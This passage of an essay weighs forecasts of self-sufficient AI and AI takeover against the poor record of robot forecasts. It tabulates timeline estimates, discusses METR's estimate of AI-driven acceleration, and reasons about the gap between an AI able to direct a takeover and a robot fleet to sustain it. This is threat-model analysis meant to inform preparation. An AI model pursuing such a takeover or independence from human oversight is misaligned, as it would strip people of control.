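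| Forecast | Date or odds | Robots required |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | More likely than not by 2036 | Millions, or tiny self-copying machines instead |
| Self-sufficient AI (Lee) | Median about 2076 | Probably 100 million or more, cheap and durable |
| Full automation (Erdil) | Median 2040 | Many |
| AI that can do all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% before 2028 | None |
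| AI takeover (Christiano) | About 10% within a year | No new fleet, though existing weapons could matter |

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Predictions about robots have usually been too optimistic. ARK Invest's forecast of industrial robot sales in 2025 was several times too high, and Ford missed its 2021 target for mass-producing a car without a steering wheel. Many of these forecasts came from people with something to sell, but Lee, who had nothing to gain, was also too optimistic when he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere.

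Recent forecasts of AI software have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved those dates much earlier.

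The main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4%. The new evidence is imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

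Several alarming forecasts published in November 2026 are not independent of each other. Mowshowitz describes both the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's predictions as reactions to METR's report. If METR overestimated the speed-up, both would probably need revising. Mowshowitz, who also thinks AI is moving very fast, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

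If AI keeps arriving earlier than forecasters expect and robots keep arriving later, the time between them will be longer than the forecasts suggest. Suppose forecasters expect an AI capable of directing a takeover in 2032 and a robot fleet large enough to sustain it in 2034. If the AI comes two years early and the fleet two years late, the gap is six years instead of two. People would have longer to respond before an AI no longer needed them, but they would also face a dangerous AI two years sooner than they had planned.

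However, the two errors might not both continue. Engineers had little help from AI when they built the robots that arrived late. If AI learns to do engineering and management better than people, it could write the missing software, redesign the weak joints and plan the factories. So the poor record of robot forecasts is good evidence about the next two or three years, but much weaker evidence about what happens after such an AI exists.
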